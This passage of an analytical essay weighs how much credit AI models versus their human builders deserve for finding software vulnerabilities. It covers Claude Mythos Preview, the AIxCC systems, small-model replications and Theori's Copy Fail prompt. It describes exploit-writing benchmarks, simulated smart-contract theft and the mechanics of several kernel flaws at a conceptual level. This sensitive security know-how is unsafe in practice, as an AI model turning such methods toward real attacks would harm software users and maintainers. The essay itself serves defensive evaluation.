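The AI Cyber Challenge banned human help only once a round started. Before that, teams could build as much of their knowledge into their systems as they liked. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025) mentions two years of work on the company's entry. Five of the seven finalists collected sample inputs from public sources in advance and wrote software to match them to the fuzzing harnesses. Some teams gave their agents written advice on particular types of flaw. Team Atlanta rebuilt program-analysis tools that could not handle large projects, and tested its models every day on its own set of problems.

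The teams also had three unscored rehearsal rounds under the same conditions as the final. Nobody could intervene during these either, but afterwards the teams could study what had gone wrong and fix it.

The human judgement built into a system can also be wrong. Team Atlanta had told its system to skip files with "fuzz" in their path so that it would not patch fuzzing harnesses by mistake. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names. The rule could have stopped the system from patching anything, and nobody could have corrected it once the final began.

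None of this preparation contained the answers, because the teams didn't know which flaws the organisers had planted or what other flaws the code contained. It was general setup in the sense used earlier, and so were XBOW's validators, since the same check for cross-site scripting works on any site. A system that finds an unknown flaw with such help has made the specific discovery itself. Its builders deserve credit for how often it succeeds, even if they weren't watching the run.

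The results are not evidence that a language model could have done the same without the builders. Another team also could not use Atlantis without changing it. *OSS-CRS* (2026), which describes a project to run the contest systems on everyday open-source software, reports four categories of changes made to fit Atlantis into the project. Each of Atlantis's bug-finding systems also lost some components as a result.

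The line between the builders and the AI was not always clear. Zhang and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the code in FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, was "vibe-coded", meaning that people described what they wanted and a language model wrote it. A language model working under human direction had therefore partly built the harness months before the unattended run.

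## Claude Mythos Preview: a one-paragraph prompt and what surrounded it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that had found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, according to Anthropic's launch page. The company did not release it to the public, but gave software makers and maintainers access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix their own code first.

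XBOW and the contest systems relied on purpose-built software that engineers had spent months or years writing, whereas Anthropic's researchers ran the ordinary Claude Code agent with a short prompt. Much less human expertise went into the harness, so these results are better evidence of what the model itself can do.

### The published procedure

Carlini and colleagues, who ran the searches, first put the target program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model then scores each source file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins may get a 5. The caption code in the photo library would presumably score high.

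The harness runs many agents in parallel and directs each to focus on a different file, mainly so that hundreds of them don't find the same flaw. Each agent receives a paragraph that "essentially amounts to" a request to find a security vulnerability in the program. The agent reads the code, hypothesizes a flaw and runs the program to test for it, adding debugging code as needed. It then either states that it found nothing or produces a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the problem.

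Another Mythos Preview agent then has to confirm that the report is "real and interesting". This removes flaws that are technically valid but affect almost nobody. Anthropic then sends the most severe findings to professional human contractors, who validate them before they reach a maintainer.

The prompt reveals far less than Heelan's, which named the type of flaw and explained how ksmbd worked. But Carlini and colleagues paraphrase it, so the full paragraph may contain advice they left out. They had used the same harness in earlier searches with other models, so it is general setup. The main work for each target was getting the program to run in the container.

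For the FreeBSD operating system, they also asked the model to write exploits, or working attacks, so that they could report the worst flaws first. After going through hundreds of files over several hours, the model produced an exploit for a 17-year-old flaw. Fort later gave small models only the function containing this flaw.

### What "without human intervention" covers

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found almost all the flaws "without any human intervention after an initial prompt". Anthropic's launch page uses the stronger wording "entirely autonomously, without any human steering".

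The first statement describes an unattended run and fits the procedure. The second is too broad, because somebody who picks OpenBSD and pays for a thousand runs on it has steered the search. Both statements allow for exceptions, but neither page gives their number or describes them. Anthropic set and reported its own conditions, whereas DARPA enforced the conditions on the contest systems. External researchers could not repeat the searches because they had no access to the model, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out.

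| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which projects to search | Anthropic's researchers |
| Which files to search first | The model, through its scores |
| What to suspect and how to test it | The model |
| How to confirm a memory error | A crash checker that the researchers provided |
| How many runs to pay for | Anthropic's researchers |
| Which reports to discard first | A second agent running the same model |
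| Which reports to send to maintainers | Contractors and Anthropic's staff |
| Which flaws to describe in public | Anthropic's researchers, from those already patched |

Anthropic's choice of projects reduces the model's share of the credit only slightly. Anthropic picked famous, heavily audited software, which makes flaws harder to find, and a project's name contains no information about where its flaws are.

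The focus on memory errors matters more. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons for it, in rough order of priority:

1. Operating systems, browsers and other critical programs use languages that permit such errors.
2. People have already removed the easy ones from this software, so the remaining ones are a good test.
3. A crash checker can confirm them.
4. The research team has long experience with them and can validate them quickly.

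The last two reasons concern what the team could check. As with XBOW, people concentrated on the flaws their methods could confirm, and the results are less informative about other kinds. Mythos Preview did find many logic flaws, such as ways to log in without a password, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge having no near-perfect check for these, so human reviewers deserve more of the credit for those findings.

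But a crash checker doesn't show where to look. In the video software FFmpeg, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times, according to Anthropic. Only a video frame unlike any in normal use triggers it. Fuzzers can use the same checker, so it can't explain why the model found a flaw they had missed. The search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and also turned up several flaws that Carlini and colleagues consider important. They don't put the 16-year-old flaw in the most severe class and think an attacker would struggle to use it.

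The published examples are a small and favourable selection. The researchers could safely describe only findings that maintainers had patched, which were fewer than 1 percent of the total by April, and from these they chose ones they found particularly interesting. For some of the rest they published hashes, short codes computed from a document, so that Anthropic can later prove it had the document in April. They point out that a hash is not evidence of what the document contains.

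The researchers' claim about autonomy also applies more fully to discovery than to some of the exploits. For several web browsers, the model found the flaws and built a first exploit alone. The researchers then "worked with" it to make the attacks more severe, so the final versions were joint work.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD's networking code keeps a list of the pieces of a transmission that are still missing. The code that updates this list fails only if a number is both below one limit and above a second, higher limit, which looks impossible. Mythos Preview found that a missing check lets an outsider supply an extreme number, and that both comparisons then overflow and give the wrong answer. An attacker could use this to crash the machine remotely.

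No single line of code contains this flaw, and the model had to combine several observations. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody helped it do so.

The search cost under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, an average of less than $20 each. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the researchers say that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars. This flaw was the most critical, however, and the researchers don't describe the others.

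Heelan's hundred runs all used the same request and the same code. Anthropic's agents started from different files, so many of the thousand runs were needed just to cover the code. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many agents started from the file with the flaw, or how many of those found it. One success in one attempt would suggest a very reliable model, while one in fifty would mean that the discovery depended largely on repeated attempts. The model made the discovery in either case, but the success rate would affect what to expect from a single run.

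Anthropic's main contribution during the search was paying for a thousand runs, more than most volunteer projects would fund. The discovery would not have happened without that money, but the funding gave the model no information about the flaw.

### How well the findings held up

By April, contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues do not say how they chose the 198 reports or whether the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own.

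A later and more widely repeated figure is 90.6 percent, which Lbath and colleagues cite as confirmation by independent firms. It comes from Anthropic's own progress update on Project Glasswing, dated May 22, 2026. By then Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidate findings, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a small number of cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real.

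Anthropic had hired the firms, but they had no part in the discoveries, so their review is much better evidence than the company's word alone. It also limits how much credit reviewers can claim, because they removed only about one in ten of those left after the model had filtered its own reports. At XBOW, nobody outside the company knows how many false reports the staff removed.

The same assessment found the model less reliable on severity. Of the 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical, only 1,094, or 62.4 percent, were still rated high or critical after review. Exact agreement on severity cannot have been higher than that, because any finding on which the firms fully agreed with the model would have kept its rating. Leaving out the false positives raises the maximum only to 69 percent, still far below April's 89 percent. April's figure may have been higher because the 198 early reports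 included more findings that the model had rated medium or low, or because they were a lucky sample.

Maintainers gave even lower severity ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. People therefore still did much of the work of deciding which flaws mattered.

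A "real" flaw is also not always new. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a guide to the company's public count of findings, explains that confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that a maintainer will probably never fix. The duplicates, like XBOW's, should not count as discoveries.

Garrity doubted the confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. These counts are weak evidence against the rate because Anthropic's definition of "withdrawn" covers duplicates of known issues and entries replaced after an edit, as well as retracted findings. Garrity's other example is more direct. The maintainer of the data-transfer program curl received five findings, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. But five is a very small sample, and at the cryptography library wolfSSL, 97 percent of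 reports written by language models were confirmed, according to Lbath and colleagues.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November 2 and confirmed 94.2 percent. This figure covers all Claude models, so it can't replace the 90.6 percent as a measure of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them directly, without a firm's check. Maintainers had patched 629, about 12 percent. The share was 6 percent in May, when Coopersmith (2026) copied the first totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable sign of impact than confirmations, but patches come slowly because they also depend on how much time volunteers have.

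### The same tasks with earlier Claude models

A weaker model might have done nearly as well with the same container, prompt and budget, so the strongest evidence for crediting Mythos Preview comes from tasks that Anthropic also gave its earlier models. Most of these tasks start from a flaw someone has already found.

| Task | What the model received | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
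| Firefox exploits, several hundred attempts | Flaws already found | 2 successes | 181 successes |
| OSS-Fuzz, one run on each of about 7,000 entry points | A program and a place where input enters | Roughly 150 to 275 low-level crashes | 595 low-level crashes |
| ExploitGym, 898 tasks | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | 15 successes | 157 successes |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | A known flaw and its patch | 0 full successes | 21 full successes |

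The Firefox test began with a search in early 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, scanned nearly 6,000 files and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. The researchers then asked it to write exploits for them, and it succeeded twice in about $4,000 worth of attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. That figure counts successful attempts rather than different flaws, and the test environment lacked some of Firefox's defences, but the gap is still too large to be luck. Because Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, the test measures how well a model can exploit flaws, not how well it can find them.

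*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports two academic tests with the same limit. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, every model could trigger the flaws it was given, but only Mythos Preview regularly used them to take control of the program. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview also reached the goal 69 times without using the flaw it was given, compared with 21 times for Opus 4.6. Some of these alternative routes may have been discoveries of a sort, but the programs were old versions with known flaws, so the models may have remembered some of the routes.

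The OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to measuring discovery. The models had to find crashes themselves in about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash of each run on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 reached the first step 150 to 175 times and the second about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues don't make clear whether the first number includes the second, so Mythos Preview produced between two and four times as many low-level crashes, depending on how they counted. Mythos Preview reached the top step, where an attacker fully controls what the program does next, on ten targets, and the older models reached it on none.

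A lead of two to four times is substantial, but much smaller than the ninetyfold lead in the Firefox test. The smaller lead is also an imperfect measure of discovery, because a crash may be harmless, several crashes may have one cause, and the entry points show where outside input arrives.

Another test by Cheng and colleagues combines both skills. Models had to find a flaw in each of 12 smart contracts, small programs that hold digital money, and use it to steal the funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12, and it took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next model. People had robbed all of these contracts in real life, so each was certain to contain a usable flaw.

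Earlier models had also found many zero-days. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (February 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious ones with little or no prompting. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview finds more flaws, and more severe ones, but they don't publish a comparison in which both models searched the same projects on the same budget and reviewers counted the confirmed vulnerabilities.

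*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a June 2026 post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, rejects the idea that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. That criticism is fair. The claim that Mythos is no better is hard to reconcile with the OSS-Fuzz result, although Anthropic ran that test itself. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* adds that independent evaluations put the model's general cybersecurity skills well above those of its rivals, but those skills are not quite the same as finding vulnerabilities.

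### Engineers without security training

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with "no formal security training" asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that let an attacker run code on a remote machine. The engineers left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

If this is typical, it is strong evidence that the model deserves the credit, because the operator's expertise could not have produced the result. The operators would not have needed much expertise to check the result either, since they could see whether the exploit took control of the test machine. Heelan, by contrast, had to judge o3's written argument.

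The account is one sentence long. It leaves out how many engineers succeeded and how many others woke up without a result. It also omits the targets, who chose them, the prompts, the cost, and whether the engineers used the harness that their security colleagues had built. Even without formal security training, software engineers at an AI company know a lot about code and directing models, and they can ask expert colleagues for help. A proper test would give novices and specialists the same targets and budget and count every attempt. The report shows that such a success is possible, but not how often it happens or whether someone outside Anthropic would achieve it.

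### Results from partners

According to Anthropic, about 50 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by May, and together with Anthropic they had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

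These results matter because the partners had to deal with the findings in their own software. They are less useful for dividing credit, since Anthropic's summary does not describe what each partner's staff did. The partners also knew their own code, and some had better tools than a one-paragraph prompt, so it would be wrong to assume that every later total came from that prompt. In May, Anthropic began to share the tools that it and its partners had used, including written instructions, a harness that maps a codebase and sorts the findings, and a program that works out where attackers are likely to strike.

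Mozilla's results show why credit is hard to apportion. Anthropic points out that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for version 148. But Mozilla had built its own harness between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the more capable models and better techniques for directing them. People and automated signals determined which files and functions to search, and the basic request told the model that the code contained a bug.

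Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It usually assigns these ratings without building an exploit. For memory errors, it relies on the type of crash AddressSanitizer reports and assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit the error.

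## Small models given the flaws that Mythos Preview found

A discovery is weaker evidence of a model's special ability if a much smaller model could have made it. Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort argued that much smaller models could have made Mythos Preview's best-known finds. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He first gave small models the flawed code directly, then built a scanner that had a small model read an entire operating-system kernel. Other researchers have since tested both approaches.

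AISLE has a commercial interest in the outcome. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE sells such a system. In a promotional post, AISLE also cites his research and argues that defenders can do without expensive models.

### Eight models and one function

The main test used the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, which Mythos Preview had found while going through hundreds of files. It is the same kind of flaw as the caption flaw in the photo library, but in a more dangerous place. FreeBSD's file server copies a login credential of up to 400 bytes from a network packet into an area of memory with only 96 bytes free. In *rpcsec_gss*, the note accompanying the fix, the FreeBSD developer markj (2026) explains that the code never checked whether the credential would fit.

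Fort gave eight models the function that does the copying. He told them that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length of the copied data came from the packet. Each model got one request and no tools, and all eight spotted the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at each step and costs $0.11 per million tokens. OpenAI released it months before the flaw became public, so it could not have memorised the answer.

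The models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, where a missing check and two overflowing comparisons combine to cause a crash. Fort gave GPT-OSS-120b an A+ for reconstructing the whole flaw and Kimi K2 an A- for a partial explanation. The other six got grades from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B got the F for calling the code "robust to such scenarios".

The models also received hints about this flaw. Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained them, such as a suggestion to consider "wraparound", where a number grows too large and starts again from the other end. Wraparound is what makes the two comparisons fail, but DeepSeek R1 still dismissed the possibility.

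Fort describes the models' abilities as "jagged", meaning that they vary from task to task without following size or price. He also tested more than 25 models on a short piece of Java that looks vulnerable but is safe. Several small models recognised that it was safe, while many larger ones did not. This is weak evidence that small models are better at this kind of task, because the test used a single snippet from a well-known collection that was probably in the training data, and two large models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got it right every time.

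### The patched function

A model that calls every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD. Chase Brower, a reader, gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected function and found that it still reported a vulnerability. Fort considered this a fair test and ran the models on both versions of the function, most of them three times per version.

Every model found the flaw in every run on the unpatched code. On the patched code, the six models with complete results produced 12 false positives in 18 runs. GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral once. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time. The most common mistake was arguing that a negative length could bypass the new check, although the length is stored in a form that cannot be negative.

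The models identified the unsafe copy in the old code and explained why it was unsafe, so their success there was still more than a lucky guess. But an operator who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble using these reports, because three of the six models reported a flaw whether or not it was there. Most ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than a patched function, which still contains the suspicious-looking copy.

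Fort accepts that such a model "would drown maintainers in noise" and concludes that the harness has to catch its mistakes. That is reasonable, but this test had no harness that could catch them.

### Whether a harness could have done the pointing

Fort calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But he argues that isolating the function was not an unfair advantage, because a well-designed harness would narrow the code in the same way before asking a model to look for flaws.

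The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, rejected this in the Hacker News discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. He called the method "completely broken" and pointed out the conflict of interest. He argued that giving small models separate pieces of a program won't find everything a large model finds. He had recently found many Redis bugs with three prompts and a couple of shell scripts, and said that weaker models had failed at the same task.

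The security company Semgrep measured how much isolating the vulnerable function helps. It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw, and then only the function, with eight runs per model in each case. The table shows how often the three best-known models gave the right flaw, at least in part, as their main finding.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
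|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Some of the improvement is automatic, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name another. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also explained part of how the FreeBSD flaw worked in all eight of their function-only runs. With the whole file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven runs, but only after starting with a wrong finding.

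These numbers support the critics, because the same models went from near-total failure to near-total success when given one function instead of one file. They also understate how much help Fort's models had, since Semgrep had already chosen the right file out of thousands and its prompt asked for "the vulnerability", which implies that there is one. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, so the results don't show whether it would have done better with the same file and eight attempts. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it has an interest in its conclusion that language models work best when conventional software first picks out the code to examine.

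People also disagree about whether the small models understood the OpenBSD flaw even when they had the right function. On his blog, antirez reports trying GPT-OSS-120b, the model Fort gave an A+. He argues that weak models notice a missing check and a possible overflow because both are familiar patterns, but don't see how the two combine to cause a crash. His description fits one of Semgrep's runs well, in which DeepSeek R1 named every part of the flaw, earning full marks under the scoring rules, and then concluded that the code was safe.

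The answer that Fort graded A+ also included example packet values and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD had made. Variation in the model's answers from run to run could explain why Fort and antirez saw different results, but neither reports enough runs on this flaw to show which result is typical.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* comes closer to testing Fort's claim about harnesses. The company, which also sells security software, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. People chose the file, the model divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk. One FreeBSD prompt names the vulnerable function and gives a range of 58 lines. The model chose that range itself in the planning step, so this narrowing should count as the model's work rather than as a hint from the researchers.

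| Flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a cryptography library | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg | Partial results only | Partial results only |
| wolfSSL | Partial results only | Partial results only |

In wolfSSL, the closest run reached the right code but identified the wrong missing check. The model concluded that an attacker might supply data of the wrong length, when the real danger was that the library accepted unsuitable cryptographic methods. A maintainer who followed that report could have fixed the wrong problem.

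Opus 4.6 never found the OpenBSD flaw when Semgrep gave it the whole file, but it found the flaw every time in Vidoc's test, where it first divided the file into chunks. The two companies used different prompts and scoring, so the comparison is rough. It is still good evidence that a harness can isolate the flawed code within a file, at least with a strong model. It doesn't show whether a harness can do the same for small models, which Vidoc did not test, or choose which file to examine. Vidoc puts the cost at under $30 per file, so a kernel of 35,000 files could cost up to about $1 million. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false findings came from the other 41 chunks of the FreeBSD file.

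Some accounts overstate what the two tests showed. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presents the tests together as a sign that even small, open models can reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic showed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* credits AISLE with replicating "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes". But Fort's test covered only two flaws, and most of the small models failed on one of them.

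### A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel

Fort soon tried a search in which nobody pointed the model at anything. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines of code that treats every file in the same way:

1. A small model writes a briefing on the file, covering what it does, where outside input enters and how large its areas of memory are.
2. The model reads the file again with this briefing and lists possible flaws.
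3. The model reviews each serious finding several times as a sceptic. It can search the rest of the codebase for a check that would make the flaw harmless. A final request to a small model produces the verdict.

The scanner never runs the program, so a crash checker can't confirm its findings.

Before using it on the kernel, Fort tested it on the 1,653-line file that had contained the FreeBSD flaw. The table compares the results with his earlier test of the isolated function. Each number is how many of three runs were correct. A run was correct if it found the flaw in the old code or did not report it in the patched code.

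| Model | Function alone, old code | Function alone, patched | Nano-analyzer, old file | Nano-analyzer, patched file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | not tested | not tested | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | not tested | not tested | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | not tested | 3 | 3 |

Overall, nano-analyzer found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the patched file. GPT-OSS-20b went from zero correct runs to three on patched code but found the flaw in one fewer run. This is Fort's best evidence that a harness can make up for a small model's weaknesses, although three runs per model is very few. The patched-file score also counts only false reports of this flaw, so a run that reported nonexistent flaws elsewhere in the file would still count as correct.

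Fort points out that the scanner handles each file separately, so scanning a whole directory would give the same result for this file. That is true of detection, but in a large scan the finding would also have to rank high enough for somebody to read it.

Fort then ran nano-analyzer with GPT-5.4-nano on FreeBSD's entire kernel directory, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the model's own triage. He sorted them by confidence and used coding assistants to review the top 30 to 40 in more depth. He writes that "a number" of these were real but doesn't say how many. Together, this scan, a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and the tests on known flaws cost less than $100 in API fees.

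FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the bugs, but the publicly described ones are minor. In *Re*, a reply to Fort on a FreeBSD mailing list, Macklem (2026) accepted a fix for an arithmetic error in the file where Mythos Preview had found its flaw. FreeBSD had corrected the same error in another copy of the code in 2017 but never updated the kernel's copy. Macklem did not think the error had caused a serious problem. He put off fixing a timing error in the same function, which he also thought was unlikely to cause serious trouble.

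Fort also reported a memory error in FreeBSD's networking code that appeared to be 26 years old, and included a proof of concept that triggered it under AddressSanitizer. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating when he published his account. In June, FreeBSD (2026) credited him and two other teams with finding a buffer overflow in a networking library, but it isn't clear from the advisory whether this was the same error.

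The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had previously found, and Fort expects it to miss many complex logic flaws. He does not report that it found the OpenBSD flaw, the harder of the two in his first test.

AISLE's better-known FreeBSD discoveries came from a different system, its full commercial one, operated by the researcher Joshua Rogers. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counts three vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic, including one of Anthropic's from late March. The post doesn't name the models AISLE used, so readers can't tell what a small model contributed. It also doesn't compare how much code each company searched or how much each spent.

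### Who did what in the nano-analyzer scan

AISLE chose the target, a kernel where Anthropic had just found a serious flaw. Nobody narrowed down the code to scan, except to skip very large files and those unlikely to contain code. This answers the main criticism of Fort's first test, at least for the new bugs. According to *Nano-analyzer*, the guide AISLE published with the tool, the scanner examines each file on its own and will often miss flaws that depend on several files.

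The prompt was the same for every file, so it could not reveal where a flaw was. But the guide describes the prompts and their worked examples as "heavily tuned" to memory errors in C and C++, and the FreeBSD flaw is one of these. Fort had studied that flaw before he released the scanner, so the prompts, though general, may suit it unusually well. This doubt does not apply to the bugs he didn't know about.

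AISLE built the harness, and a surprising amount of that work went into reading the model's answers. GPT-5.4-nano could spot an old kernel overflow but could not reliably report its findings in the requested format.

The last filter matters most for credit. The small model reduced its suspicions to hundreds of findings, most of which nobody has publicly assessed. Coding assistants and AISLE's staff then picked out the real bugs from the top 30 to 40. Fort calls this review "essential" but doesn't say which models the assistants used. If they were large ones, the confirmed bugs were the joint work of a small model that flagged them and a large one that recognised them as real. The scan therefore shows that a small model can put real bugs on a list short enough to review, but not that it can tell which findings on the list are real.

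### An independent rerun on about 50 files

clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, reran nano-analyzer on the part of the old FreeBSD kernel that contains the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. The author, who teaches a paid course on such methods, used two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card.

Both runs missed the flaw. Google's Gemma 4 31B described a length check that the code does not contain, so it dismissed the flaw before the triage stage. GPT-OSS-20b reported the flaw, but its three reviews were uncertain, valid and uncertain, and the scanner dropped the finding.

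In repeat runs, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 scans of that file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 triages. The original misses were therefore partly bad luck. But clearbluejar knew which file to rescan and which finding to reconsider. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would have had to repeat the work on all 50 files, and every repetition would have added false positives.

False positives were the bigger problem. Gemma's original run ended with 30 findings marked as valid, and clearbluejar checked all of them against the source code. Only one was real, an unrelated bug that could make the program lock up.

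clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could actually reach the suspect code. This cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. Since the model had not changed, the extra stage deserves the credit for the shorter lists. It is less certain that the stage keeps real discoveries. The FreeBSD flaw was not among Gemma's 30 findings, so clearbluejar had to supply it separately, and it passed in five out of five attempts. The post does not state whether the one real bug on the original list survived.

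All the runs together cost about $12, so scanning the 50 files repeatedly would have been cheap. Reading the results would have taken a lot of work, because even the shorter lists needed checking by hand.

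## Copy Fail: a researcher's hint and an hour of scanning

Fort's scanner used the same prompt for every file in the FreeBSD kernel. For Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the prompt included a researcher's observation about that particular code. Theori, the company that found the flaw, published the full prompt. Because it is only three sentences long, readers can see unusually easily what the researcher passed on and what he left for the AI tool to work out.

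Linux keeps recently used files in memory, in an area called the page cache, so programs don't have to read them from the disk each time. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let an ordinary user alter the cached copy of a file they had permission only to read, and so take full control of the machine. Nearly every Linux system had contained the flaw since 2017. Theori reported it on March 23, 2026, and made it public on April 29, four weeks after kernel developers fixed it.

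*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), Theori's own account, traces the discovery to Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the company. In earlier work for kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays people for breaking into the Linux kernel, Lee had mapped AF_ALG, an interface that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption code. He realised that a program could combine AF_ALG with splice(), which passes data along without copying it, to feed pages of cached files into that code. He suspected that mistakes about where such pages had come from might be a little-explored source of vulnerabilities.

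Other Theori researchers were already using Xint Code, the company's AI tool for auditing source code, on Android drivers and Apple's XNU kernel. They wanted to try it on Linux, and the encryption code was a natural place to start because the team knew it well. Lee's observation went into Xint Code's optional "operator prompt", which lets a person guide the tool. The scan took about an hour, and Xint Code ranked Copy Fail as its most severe finding.

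### What the prompt gave away

The first sentence identifies the code as the kernel's crypto subsystem. *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, puts this subsystem at about 68,000 lines and the whole kernel at more than 30 million. Choosing it cut the search to roughly 0.2% of the code. Everything that combined to cause the flaw, apart from splice(), is in the subsystem's directory.

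This narrowed the search a lot, but Theori could have paid to scan more code instead. At 68,000 lines an hour, scanning the entire kernel would take about 440 hours, and Theori could have run many scans at once. It would then have had far more findings to review.

The second sentence is a generic instruction to examine all code that ordinary programs can reach through requests to the kernel. It would suit any part of the kernel, and an experienced auditor would start there without being asked.

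The third sentence, which begins "Note one key observation", contains Lee's insight that splice() can deliver cached pages of read-only files to the crypto code's "TX scatterlists", the lists of memory areas that hold its input. It also mentions that these files include setuid binaries, which can run with an administrator's rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Xint Code thus had information about which data to follow and what an attacker might gain by changing it. The mention of setuid binaries may even have helped it rank the flaw so highly.

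But the sentence places the pages on the input side, where the encryption code is only supposed to read them. It contains nothing about the output, a faulty write, or which of the many encryption methods was to blame. Antiy credits Lee's hypothesis with already including the step that made the pages writable, but that step is not in the prompt.

The fact that Lee passed on was also publicly available, since the kernel's documentation had a section on using AF_ALG with splice(), with sample code. In *crypto*, a patch that followed the main fix, Biggers (2026) removed that section along with the feature, which he called "one of the riskiest aspects of AF_ALG". He wrote this after Copy Fail had become public, when the risk was easier to see. A language model could well have known how the feature worked. Lee's contribution was to recognise, before anyone had found the flaw, that the feature deserved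 attention.

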